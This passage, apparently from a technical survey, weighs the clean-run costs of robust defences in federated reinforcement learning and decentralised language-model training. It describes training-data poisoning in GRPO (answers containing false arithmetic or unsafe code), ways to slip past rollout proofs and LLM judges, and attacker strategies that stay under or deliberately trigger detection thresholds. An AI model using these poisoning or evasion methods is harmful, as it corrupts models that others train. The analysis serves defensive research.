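The training program used only accepted files. The system penalised contributors of rejected files and removed them from the pool. The last check would miss a reward of 1 for a wrong answer, because that value is within the limits. The validators would have to grade the answer again, and the report doesn't describe them doing so.

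### How the proof works and what it costs

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced the proof scheme. Different graphics processors round numbers differently, so an exact comparison would reject honest work. Rounding affects small internal values most, so the proof records only the 128 largest from the model's final layer, once every 32 tokens. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of 262 kilobytes for one of the models tested. At the usual precision, the validator allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale.

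A validator can check text up to 100 times faster than a contributor can generate it, because the validator already has the whole text and can process all the tokens in a single pass. The contributor has to run the model once for each new token. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check with a four-byte record per token, about half the size of TOPLOC's. This check is meant to stop contributors from submitting answers generated with outdated or modified weights.

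In Jaghouar and colleagues' system, making proofs slowed generation by about 1 per cent. Checking usually took less than a minute, while sending new weights to contributors took 14 minutes on average. The system generated answers with weights at least two steps old, so training could continue while validators worked. In a preliminary test on a much smaller model, delays of up to four steps did not reduce rewards.

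Validators saved time by checking only a random sample of submissions. If they checked one file in ten, a contributor who faked 44 files would have about a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection. That deters someone who wants repeated payment for work they haven't done, but a saboteur with a single harmful file would get it past the check nine times in ten.

Wrongly rejecting honest work could be a bigger drawback than the computation. Ong and colleagues report that their checks raised no false alarms and caught every change of model, prompt or precision. But they chose their acceptance limits after analysing errors from the same experiments, so the result is not an independent test. The check on endings can also reject honest answers. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 5 per cent at some point, an honest contributor will stop there one time in 20, and the validator will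 reject the answer.

Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how many files the validators rejected or how many of those were honest. With the checks in place, training raised the model's score from 76.6 to 78.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming benchmark. They report no run without the checks and no deliberate attack, so the results don't show how much the checks reduce performance when no one attacks, or how much an attack would reduce it.

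### Checking what an answer contains

A valid proof shows which model processed an answer, but the answer may still be harmful. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied GRPO without a central server, where each participant trains on everyone's answers. One in four participants submitted answers that earned full reward but contained irrelevant text, false arithmetic or unsafe code, or were needlessly long, and the honest participants' models learned to produce the same faults.

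Their less compute-intensive defence checks token probabilities. Honest participants generate each token from the model's 50 most likely choices, so a recipient runs the same model over an answer and rejects it if any token falls outside that list. This stopped the irrelevant text and unsafe code but not the false arithmetic, because a wrong digit can be among the 50 most likely tokens. It also failed to stop needlessly long answers, because the model itself had written them.

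With identical weights and exact arithmetic, this check would never reject an honest answer, but rounding can swap the tokens ranked 50th and 51st. If that affected one token in 100,000, about 1 per cent of honest 1,000-token answers would fail. The check also requires all participants to have the same model. Blagoev and colleagues suggest making every computation exactly reproducible and publishing the random seeds, so that others could regenerate each answer, but they did not implement this.

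The other defence uses a separate language model to check every answer and sets the reward to zero for any it classifies as malicious. It works even when participants train different models. It blocked irrelevant text and unsafe code, and the honest models unlearned the false arithmetic after about 50 rounds, but needlessly long answers still got through. A limit on answer length would help, but it could cut off honest answers to hard questions.

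The table shows the percentage of answers that different judges accepted. All are Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

| Judge | False arithmetic | Irrelevant text | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, reasons first | 1.5 | 3.8 | 74.8 |
| 14 billion, decides at once | 19.4 | 86 | 95 |
| 7 billion, reasons first | 7.4 | 38 | 83.2 |
| 32 billion, reasons first | 1.2 | 37 | 96 |

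The judge in the top row, which Blagoev and colleagues used in their defence, reasons before deciding. Reasoning made it far better at catching irrelevant text, but raised its rejection rate for honest solutions from 5 to 25 per cent, which they describe as a slight increase.

Under GRPO, rejecting a correct answer does more harm than discarding it. Suppose all 12 answers to a question are correct. Without a judge, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. If the judge rejects three, those three get −1.73 and the other nine get +0.58, so training pushes the model away from three correct answers. Random errors would partly cancel over many questions, but a judge that consistently rejected a particular style would teach the model to avoid it. The main experiments measure how often attacks succeed, not how much these rejections slow honest learning.

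The judge also takes a lot of computation. It has about nine times as many parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter models in the main experiments, so reading an answer takes roughly nine times the computation of one pass through the trained model, and any reasoning the judge writes adds to that. Each participant has to judge all 384 answers in every round. Judging would take relatively less computation with a larger trained model if, as Blagoev and colleagues argue, the judge doesn't need to grow with it.

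They tested no attacks designed to evade these defences, and warn that an adversary could write answers that manipulate the judge. They also rejected the standard approach of discarding answers with unusual rewards, because early in training it could remove the few correct ones.

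## What a defence costs when every agent is honest

When no agent is adversarial, every update that a robust rule discards or shrinks is an honest one. How much this slows learning depends mainly on why honest updates differ. If they differ only because of random noise, most robust rules lose little precision. If only a few agents have found a reward, the same rules can discard the only useful updates. If agents work in different environments, the rules can discard updates from the same honest agents in every round.

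### Ordinary noise

Suppose N honest agents estimate the same gradient and their errors follow a bell curve with variance σ². The mean of their estimates has variance σ²/N. In a large federation, the coordinate-wise median has variance (π/2) · σ²/N, about 1.57 times as large. The median of 100 agents' estimates is therefore about as precise as the mean of 64 (100 × 2/π). The loss is a constant factor, so doubling the number of agents still halves the variance and the speedup stays linear.

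The trimmed mean loses less precision. Its large-sample variance is the variance of the reports after moving each discarded value to the nearest one kept, divided by N(1 − 2α)², where α is the share trimmed from each end. With f = 10 and N = 100, this is 0.679σ²/(100 × 0.64), 6 per cent above that of the plain mean. The server discards 20 values per parameter, but its estimate is as precise as a plain mean of 94 agents' reports. With f = 30, it discards 60 values and its estimate is as precise as a plain mean of 80 reports. The discarded values still help because their positions in the sorted list determine which values the server keeps.

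The precision lost by using the geometric median depends on the number of parameters. With one parameter, the rule is the ordinary median, and 100 agents give an estimate as precise as the mean of 64. The equivalent number is 79 with two parameters, about 95 with ten, and almost 100 with several hundred. The geometric median is a weighted mean in which each update's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the result. When there are many parameters with equal noise, all honest updates lie at nearly the same distance, so their weights are nearly equal. If most of the noise lies in a few directions, the loss of precision is closer to that with only a few parameters.

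Krum outputs a single agent's update, and in a large policy even the best one is far from the true gradient. With 400 parameters, about as many as in Fan and colleagues' Cart Pole network, an update's squared error is the sum of 400 small squared errors, and this sum varies little between agents. The most accurate of 100 updates still has about 83 per cent of the typical squared error, compared with 1 per cent for the plain mean. Krum is therefore at best about as accurate as a plain mean over 1.2 agents, and adding more agents barely helps. MultiKrum avoids most of this loss by averaging many updates.

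| Rule, with 100 honest agents and 400 parameters | Equivalent number of agents under plain averaging |
|---|---|
| Geometric median | almost 100 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 10 | 94 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 updates | about 90 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 30 | 80 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64 |
| Krum | about 1 |

These figures are much more favourable to the two medians than the theorem of Ganesh and colleagues, which does not guarantee that either median benefits from collaboration. The theorem also covers skewed noise, which can bias a median no matter how many agents there are. For Krum, the theorem and the calculation agree.

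Peivand and Nosratabadi's recent microgrid comparison seems to contradict the table. Krum should have had the noisiest updates with four agents, but it earned more reward than plain averaging, while the median earned less than plain averaging. The comparison gives only one figure per rule, so variation between training runs is a more likely explanation than an advantage of Krum.

A voting ensemble divides the agents into groups, trains a separate policy on each group and lets the finished policies vote on which action to take. It loses precision because each policy learns from only one group's updates. With five groups, each policy averages a fifth of the updates, so its gradients have √5, or about 2.2, times the error they would have if it averaged them all. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* proposes such an ensemble and aims to match plain averaging when all agents are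 honest. Its summary reports that the ensemble's reward under attack is close to that of plain averaging without an attack, at least when the groups use robust rules. This would mean that the defence and the attack together reduce the reward only slightly. But two of the paper's three tasks, Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum, cap the score, so the rewards could match even if the ensemble needed much more experience to reach them.

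### Rare rewards

Many tasks give a reward only for reaching a goal, which an untrained policy rarely does. The basic policy-gradient method multiplies each trajectory's contribution by its return, so an agent that finds no reward computes a gradient of exactly zero. Suppose that in one round 10 of 100 honest agents find the reward and send a gradient of 1 for some parameter, while the other 90 send 0. The mean is 0.1, but the median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean with f = 10, because it discards the ten highest values. With either defence the policy doesn't change, so the agents are no more likely to find the reward in the next round.

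If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding the reward, more than ten agents find it in about 42 per cent of rounds, and the trimming does not remove the surplus. Averaged over many rounds, the trimmed mean is about 0.015, so the policy improves about 15 per cent as fast as it would with plain averaging. The median moves only if at least half the agents find the reward in the same round, which would almost never happen.

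*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives three examples of the same failure. If an odd number of agents each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. For a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5, the median settles at about 1.26 however many agents there are. The third example is a supervised learning experiment on handwritten digits, in which half of the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on down to the rarest. With no attackers, models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common of the ten classes. The paper advises caution with these rules when batches are small or data are unbalanced, both of which are common in reinforcement learning.

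Averaging before applying the robust rule reduces the skew. For example, each agent can average its gradient over ten times as much experience per update. Most agents then find the reward at least once, and the median report is 0.1. This keeps the full protection against adversaries but allows only a tenth as many updates from the same experience. Running averages, such as those in Ganesh and colleagues' algorithm, have a similar effect without delaying updates, but they use older gradients.

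The server can also average by *bucketing*, the random grouping that ByzPG uses. If it shuffles the 100 updates into ten groups of ten, the median of the group averages is exactly 0.1 in about 90 per cent of shuffles. But one adversary can spoil a whole group, and the median of ten groups is safe only while at most four are spoiled, so the server can withstand four adversaries instead of 49.

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the mean of its N − f nearest updates, so it keeps all 100 vectors. With f = 5, the 95 updates nearest to a 0 are 90 zeros and five ones, so each 0 becomes 5/95, or 0.053. This raises the median from 0 to 0.053, about half the true mean. With f = 10, the 90 nearest updates are all zeros, so the median stays at 0.

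Choosing a different rule would not change that last result. Any rule in the class that Ganesh and colleagues analyse must return the common value whenever all but f agents send the same vector, because the agents that agree could be the only honest ones. If f = 10 and 90 of 100 agents send 0, the rule must return 0. In a task with rare rewards the problem is temporary, because different agents find the reward in different rounds and averaging over time recovers it.

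### Honest agents in different environments

Averaging over time does not help if the same agents always send the unusual update. Suppose eight robots work on flat floors and two work in a building with ramps. For one parameter, the eight send 0 because its current value already suits them, and the two send 1 because a higher value would improve their driving. If all ten are honest, the right update is their average, 0.2. If the two are adversarial, the right update is 0. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so its error is at least 0.1 in one case or the other.

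This is a trade-off between the clean run and the attacked run. A server that returns 0.2 makes no error when every agent is honest and an error of 0.2 under attack. A server that returns 0 has an error of 0.2 in the clean run and none under attack, and one that returns 0.1 is off by 0.1 in both. The two errors always add up to at least 0.2, so in this example, any reduction in the error under attack increases the error in the clean run by the same amount.

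The general case follows from the same arithmetic. Let a share α of the agents send x and the rest 0. The two possible answers are αx and 0, so the server errs by at least αx/2 in one case. If all the agents are honest, the variance of their updates is G² = α(1 − α)x². The squared error is therefore at least

(αx/2)² = G² · α/(4(1 − α))

which is 0.01 for the robots. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) proved that a limit of this form, of order αG², also applies to the squared gradient norm that any training algorithm can guarantee. More data only makes each robot surer of its own 0 or 1. By contrast, when all agents share an environment, the lower bound of Maity and Mitra shrinks as they collect more data.

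Bucketing and mixing help some rules reach this limit, but they can't go below it. The squared error of a median or Krum can be of the order of G² even if only one agent in 100 is adversarial. If the server first averages the updates in random groups of ten, the variance between honest groups falls to about G²/10, and a single adversary can spoil only one group. The best group size is roughly proportional to 1/α, which reduces the error to the order of αG². *Fixing by Mixing* gets the same dependence on α from nearest-neighbour mixing, which needs no random grouping. In the example with the robots and f = 2, a median still returns 0 after either method, so neither helps the two robots on ramps.

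Dropping the requirement that all agents use one model also softens the limit. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's model into two parts. The agents jointly train a shared part that turns raw inputs into features, and the server combines the gradients for this part with a robust rule. Each agent then fits a small final layer, called a head, to its own data and never sends the head to the server. If one set of features can serve all the agents, the heads account for the differences between them, and honest agents' gradients for the shared part become similar. The error bound then has no term that persists because the agents' data differ, and the remaining error shrinks with more training rounds and more data per agent.

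The method is for supervised learning, and Toso and colleagues assume that each agent fits its head exactly in every round. In reinforcement learning, the robots could share the layers that process camera images and keep separate layers for choosing actions. They would then no longer share one policy, and a robot with little experience would have to learn its action layers alone. This drawback also appears in the bound, where the error from fitting the heads doesn't fall as more agents join.

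### Insurance against adversaries who do not exist

The robots also show how much error a declared budget can add to a clean run. If the operator declares f = 2, a robust rule has to return 0, because eight of the ten agents agree exactly. Its squared error in the clean run is 0.2² = 0.04, one quarter of the updates' variance of 0.16. More generally, if f of N honest agents send 1 and the rest send 0, a rule robust to f adversaries returns 0, and its squared error is f/(N − f) times the variance. Its worst-case error in a clean run is therefore at least that large.

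With 100 agents, this minimum is 0.01 of the variance for f = 1 and 0.11 for f = 10. The plain mean of 100 independent updates has a sampling variance of 0.01 on the same scale, so declaring one adversary can double the squared error in the worst case, and declaring ten can multiply it by about 12. With bell-shaped noise, declaring ten adds only 6 per cent to the variance of a trimmed mean. The error added when every agent is honest therefore depends far more on the shape of the updates' distribution than on the number of adversaries declared, and an operator can't determine it from a worst-case theorem.

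The notation in some papers hides this cost. *Fixing by Mixing* defines f as the actual number of adversaries, while the earlier definition it compares itself with uses an upper limit on their share. When f is the actual number, an error of order f/(N − 2f) seems to vanish in a clean run. But a server that applies a trimmed mean must choose how many values to discard without knowing how many agents are adversaries, so the error in a clean run depends on that choice.

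Measuring how much error a declared budget adds requires clean runs with different values of f. Maity and Mitra kept the declared share at 1 per cent in all their Gymnasium runs, so their results include this added error but can't isolate it. One result hints that the added error was noticeable. In clean runs of the Taxi task, the error fell by a factor of 3.4, from about 0.51 with 1,600 agents to 0.15 with 4,800, but tripling the number of agents should reduce ordinary noise by a factor of only 1.7. With a δ of one in a million, the formula in their proof clips about 62 per cent of the reports in the smaller federation and 31 per cent in the larger. Less clipping may explain part of the extra improvement, although the paper's Taxi figures are inconsistent with one another.

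### Defences that switch on when needed

An operator could avoid losses from unneeded protection by having the server apply a defence only when it detects signs of an attack. A simple version takes the plain mean in every round unless some update lies more than three standard deviations from the median, in which case it takes a trimmed mean with f = 10. With 100 honest agents, a single parameter and bell-shaped noise, at least one update exceeds that threshold in about 24 per cent of rounds. The loss from trimming is 6 per cent in those rounds, so the average loss over all rounds is less than 2 per cent. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces false alarms to about 0.6 per cent of rounds.

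An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it. If 10 of 100 agents are adversaries and each sends an update 2.9 standard deviations from the true value in the same direction, they move the plain mean by 0.29 standard deviations per round, almost three times its ordinary sampling error. The higher threshold causes fewer false alarms in clean runs but allows a shift of 0.39 standard deviations.

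The attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. In the task with rare rewards, plain averaging learns from the ten agents that found the reward, but the trimmed mean does not. One adversary that sends a very large update in every round would keep the server on the trimmed mean and almost completely stop learning. The trimmed mean removes the false update every time, but the honest agents still lose as much learning as they would if the server used it when no one was attacking. A server that remembers which agents caused earlier alarms can limit this attack by excluding the agent responsible.

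Memory of earlier rounds makes it possible to estimate the number of adversaries, because an honest but unlucky agent should look suspicious only occasionally. This works only if the same agents are adversarial throughout. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that training can't converge to the optimum if different agents may be adversarial in each round, and suggests registering participants so that they can't return under new names. It also criticises both versions of an earlier method by Allen-Zhu and colleagues. One version removes suspects permanently, which is risky if they are honest. The other clears its list of suspects at regular intervals, and its performance depends heavily on the length of the interval.

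An attacker can also time its attack for when the server clears the list. Suppose the server estimates f from the last 20 rounds, finds no suspicious agents, and sets f to 0. It is then using the plain mean, so an adversary that behaved honestly for those 20 rounds can move the policy anywhere in the next round. A safer design never lets the estimate fall below some minimum, but that minimum is again a declared budget, and it reduces performance when every agent is honest. In the example of the robots on ramps, even a perfect memory would not help, because the two robots send the same updates in both cases.

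Some defences adapt without an explicit switch. For example, FedPG-BR's filter rarely discards anything in a clean run if σ is correct, and the adversarial term in FedPG-BR's bound vanishes. FLAME, a rule from supervised federated learning, groups updates by direction and discards those that look suspicious. According to *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, FLAME also adds noise to the remaining updates and adapts the amount to them. Any noise it adds in a clean run makes the average less precise, even if the filter discards nothing.

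### Computation and extra experience

Robust rules take more computation than the mean, but the difference is usually small compared with the work of collecting experience. *Fault Tolerant ML* (2024) gives formulas for how the number of operations grows with the number of agents, N, and parameters, d. The table applies them, ignoring constant factors, to 100 agents and a million parameters.

| Rule | Growth | Approximate operations |
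|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | dN | 100 million |
| Median or trimmed mean | dN log N | 700 million |
| Krum | dN² | 10 billion |
| Geometric median, accurate to 1 per cent | dN + d/0.01² | 10 billion |

According to Ganesh and colleagues, the computation for the median and trimmed mean grows only in proportion to dN, because a program can find the middle or outermost values without sorting the whole list. A modern graphics processor can perform 10 billion operations in well under a second. Nearest-neighbour mixing compares every pair of updates, so it takes about as much computation as Krum. By contrast, an exact search for minimum diameter averaging becomes infeasible in large federations.

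Memory can be a greater problem. A server that takes the mean can add each update to a running total and then delete the update. For a million four-byte parameters, the running total takes up 4 megabytes. A server that sorts or compares updates generally has to hold all of them at once, which takes 400 megabytes for 100 agents. For a language model with 32 billion parameters, the 100 updates would take up nearly 13 terabytes.

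Defences that test policies, such as ComA-FedRL, also use experience that could have gone into training. In the reward-weighting defence that Ma and colleagues tested, the server's test runs add up to 2,000 episodes per agent over 200 rounds. FedPG-BR uses less extra experience, with its server adding about 10 per cent to the trajectories of a ten-agent federation. Those trajectories reduce noise even when every agent is honest, so a fair comparison would give plain averaging the same amount of extra experience.

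### The conflict with secure aggregation

A filter needs each agent's individual update, which secure aggregation hides from the server, so an operator usually has to choose between the two. If every agent is honest, choosing the filter gains nothing and exposes those updates to the server. An update computed from a small number of patients can reveal information about them. No measure of return includes this loss of privacy, even though privacy is often the reason for using federated training.

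Bucketing is a compromise in which the server runs secure aggregation separately within each group of ten agents and takes the median of the ten group averages. The server can recover only each group's total, which gives every agent some privacy, but the median can withstand only four adversaries. Groups of four would raise that limit to 12 but hide each agent among fewer others.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proposes a different rule, *centred clipping*, and describes it as compatible with secure aggregation. The server starts from a reference point, such as the previous round's result, and calculates how each update differs from it. It shortens any difference longer than a fixed radius to that radius, then adds the average difference to the reference point. It can repeat these steps for a better result. With a radius of 1 and 100 agents, a single adversary can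 contribute at most 0.01 to each step. In the task with rare rewards, clipping with this radius and a reference point of 0 gives the correct average of 0.1, because no honest update is longer than the radius. A radius of 0.5 would halve that to 0.05 in the first step.

Under secure aggregation, the server can't see individual updates, so centred clipping requires each agent to clip its own. An adversarial agent could skip this step unless the protocol also checked the length of every hidden update. Pillutla and colleagues' geometric median, which the server computes through repeated secure averages, has the same weakness.

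### The clean cost of each defence

Each upper bound in the table limits how much a defended system could lose compared with the guarantee for a federation that declares no adversaries. The actual loss may be much smaller.

| Defence | Evidence | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|
| ComA-FedRL | Measured, apparently in single runs | None visible in drone flight distance; delayed sharing and extra test episodes |
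| Weighting by server-tested rewards | Not reported | No clean run of the defended system |
| Reward-weighted microgrid rule | Measured, probably without attack | From a 0.6 per cent gain to a 9.6 per cent loss in reward |
| FedPG-BR | Proved if σ is correct | Almost none, since the server nearly always takes the plain average |
| ByzPG | Proved as an upper bound | Up to about 1 + √f times as many trajectories |
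| DecByzPG | Measured only together with attack loss | Small in total; about 66 times as many messages with 13 agents and ten agreement steps |
| Geometric median of policy gradients | Not reported | No clean run |
| Res-NHARPG | Proved as an upper bound | Up to about 1 + f²/N times as many trajectories with the best rules |
| Robust Fed-Q | Proved as an upper bound | An added error of order √(α/T) for a declared share α |
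| Robust Async-Fed-Q | Proved as an upper bound; clean runs lack a numerical baseline | An added error of order α/√T for a declared share α |
| Byzan-UCBVI | Proved as an upper bound; no experiments | More exploration of inferior actions as the declared share grows |
| Byzan-PEVI | Proved; no experiments | Excludes actions that fewer than 2f + 1 agents have recorded |
| Proofs for language-model rollouts | Measured for speed only | About 1 per cent slower generation; effect on learning not reported |
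| Language model as judge | Measured for rejections only | Rejects about 25 per cent of honest solutions; effect on learning not reported |
| Voting ensemble | Measured | Reward close to plain averaging's clean reward, even under attack; extra experience unclear |
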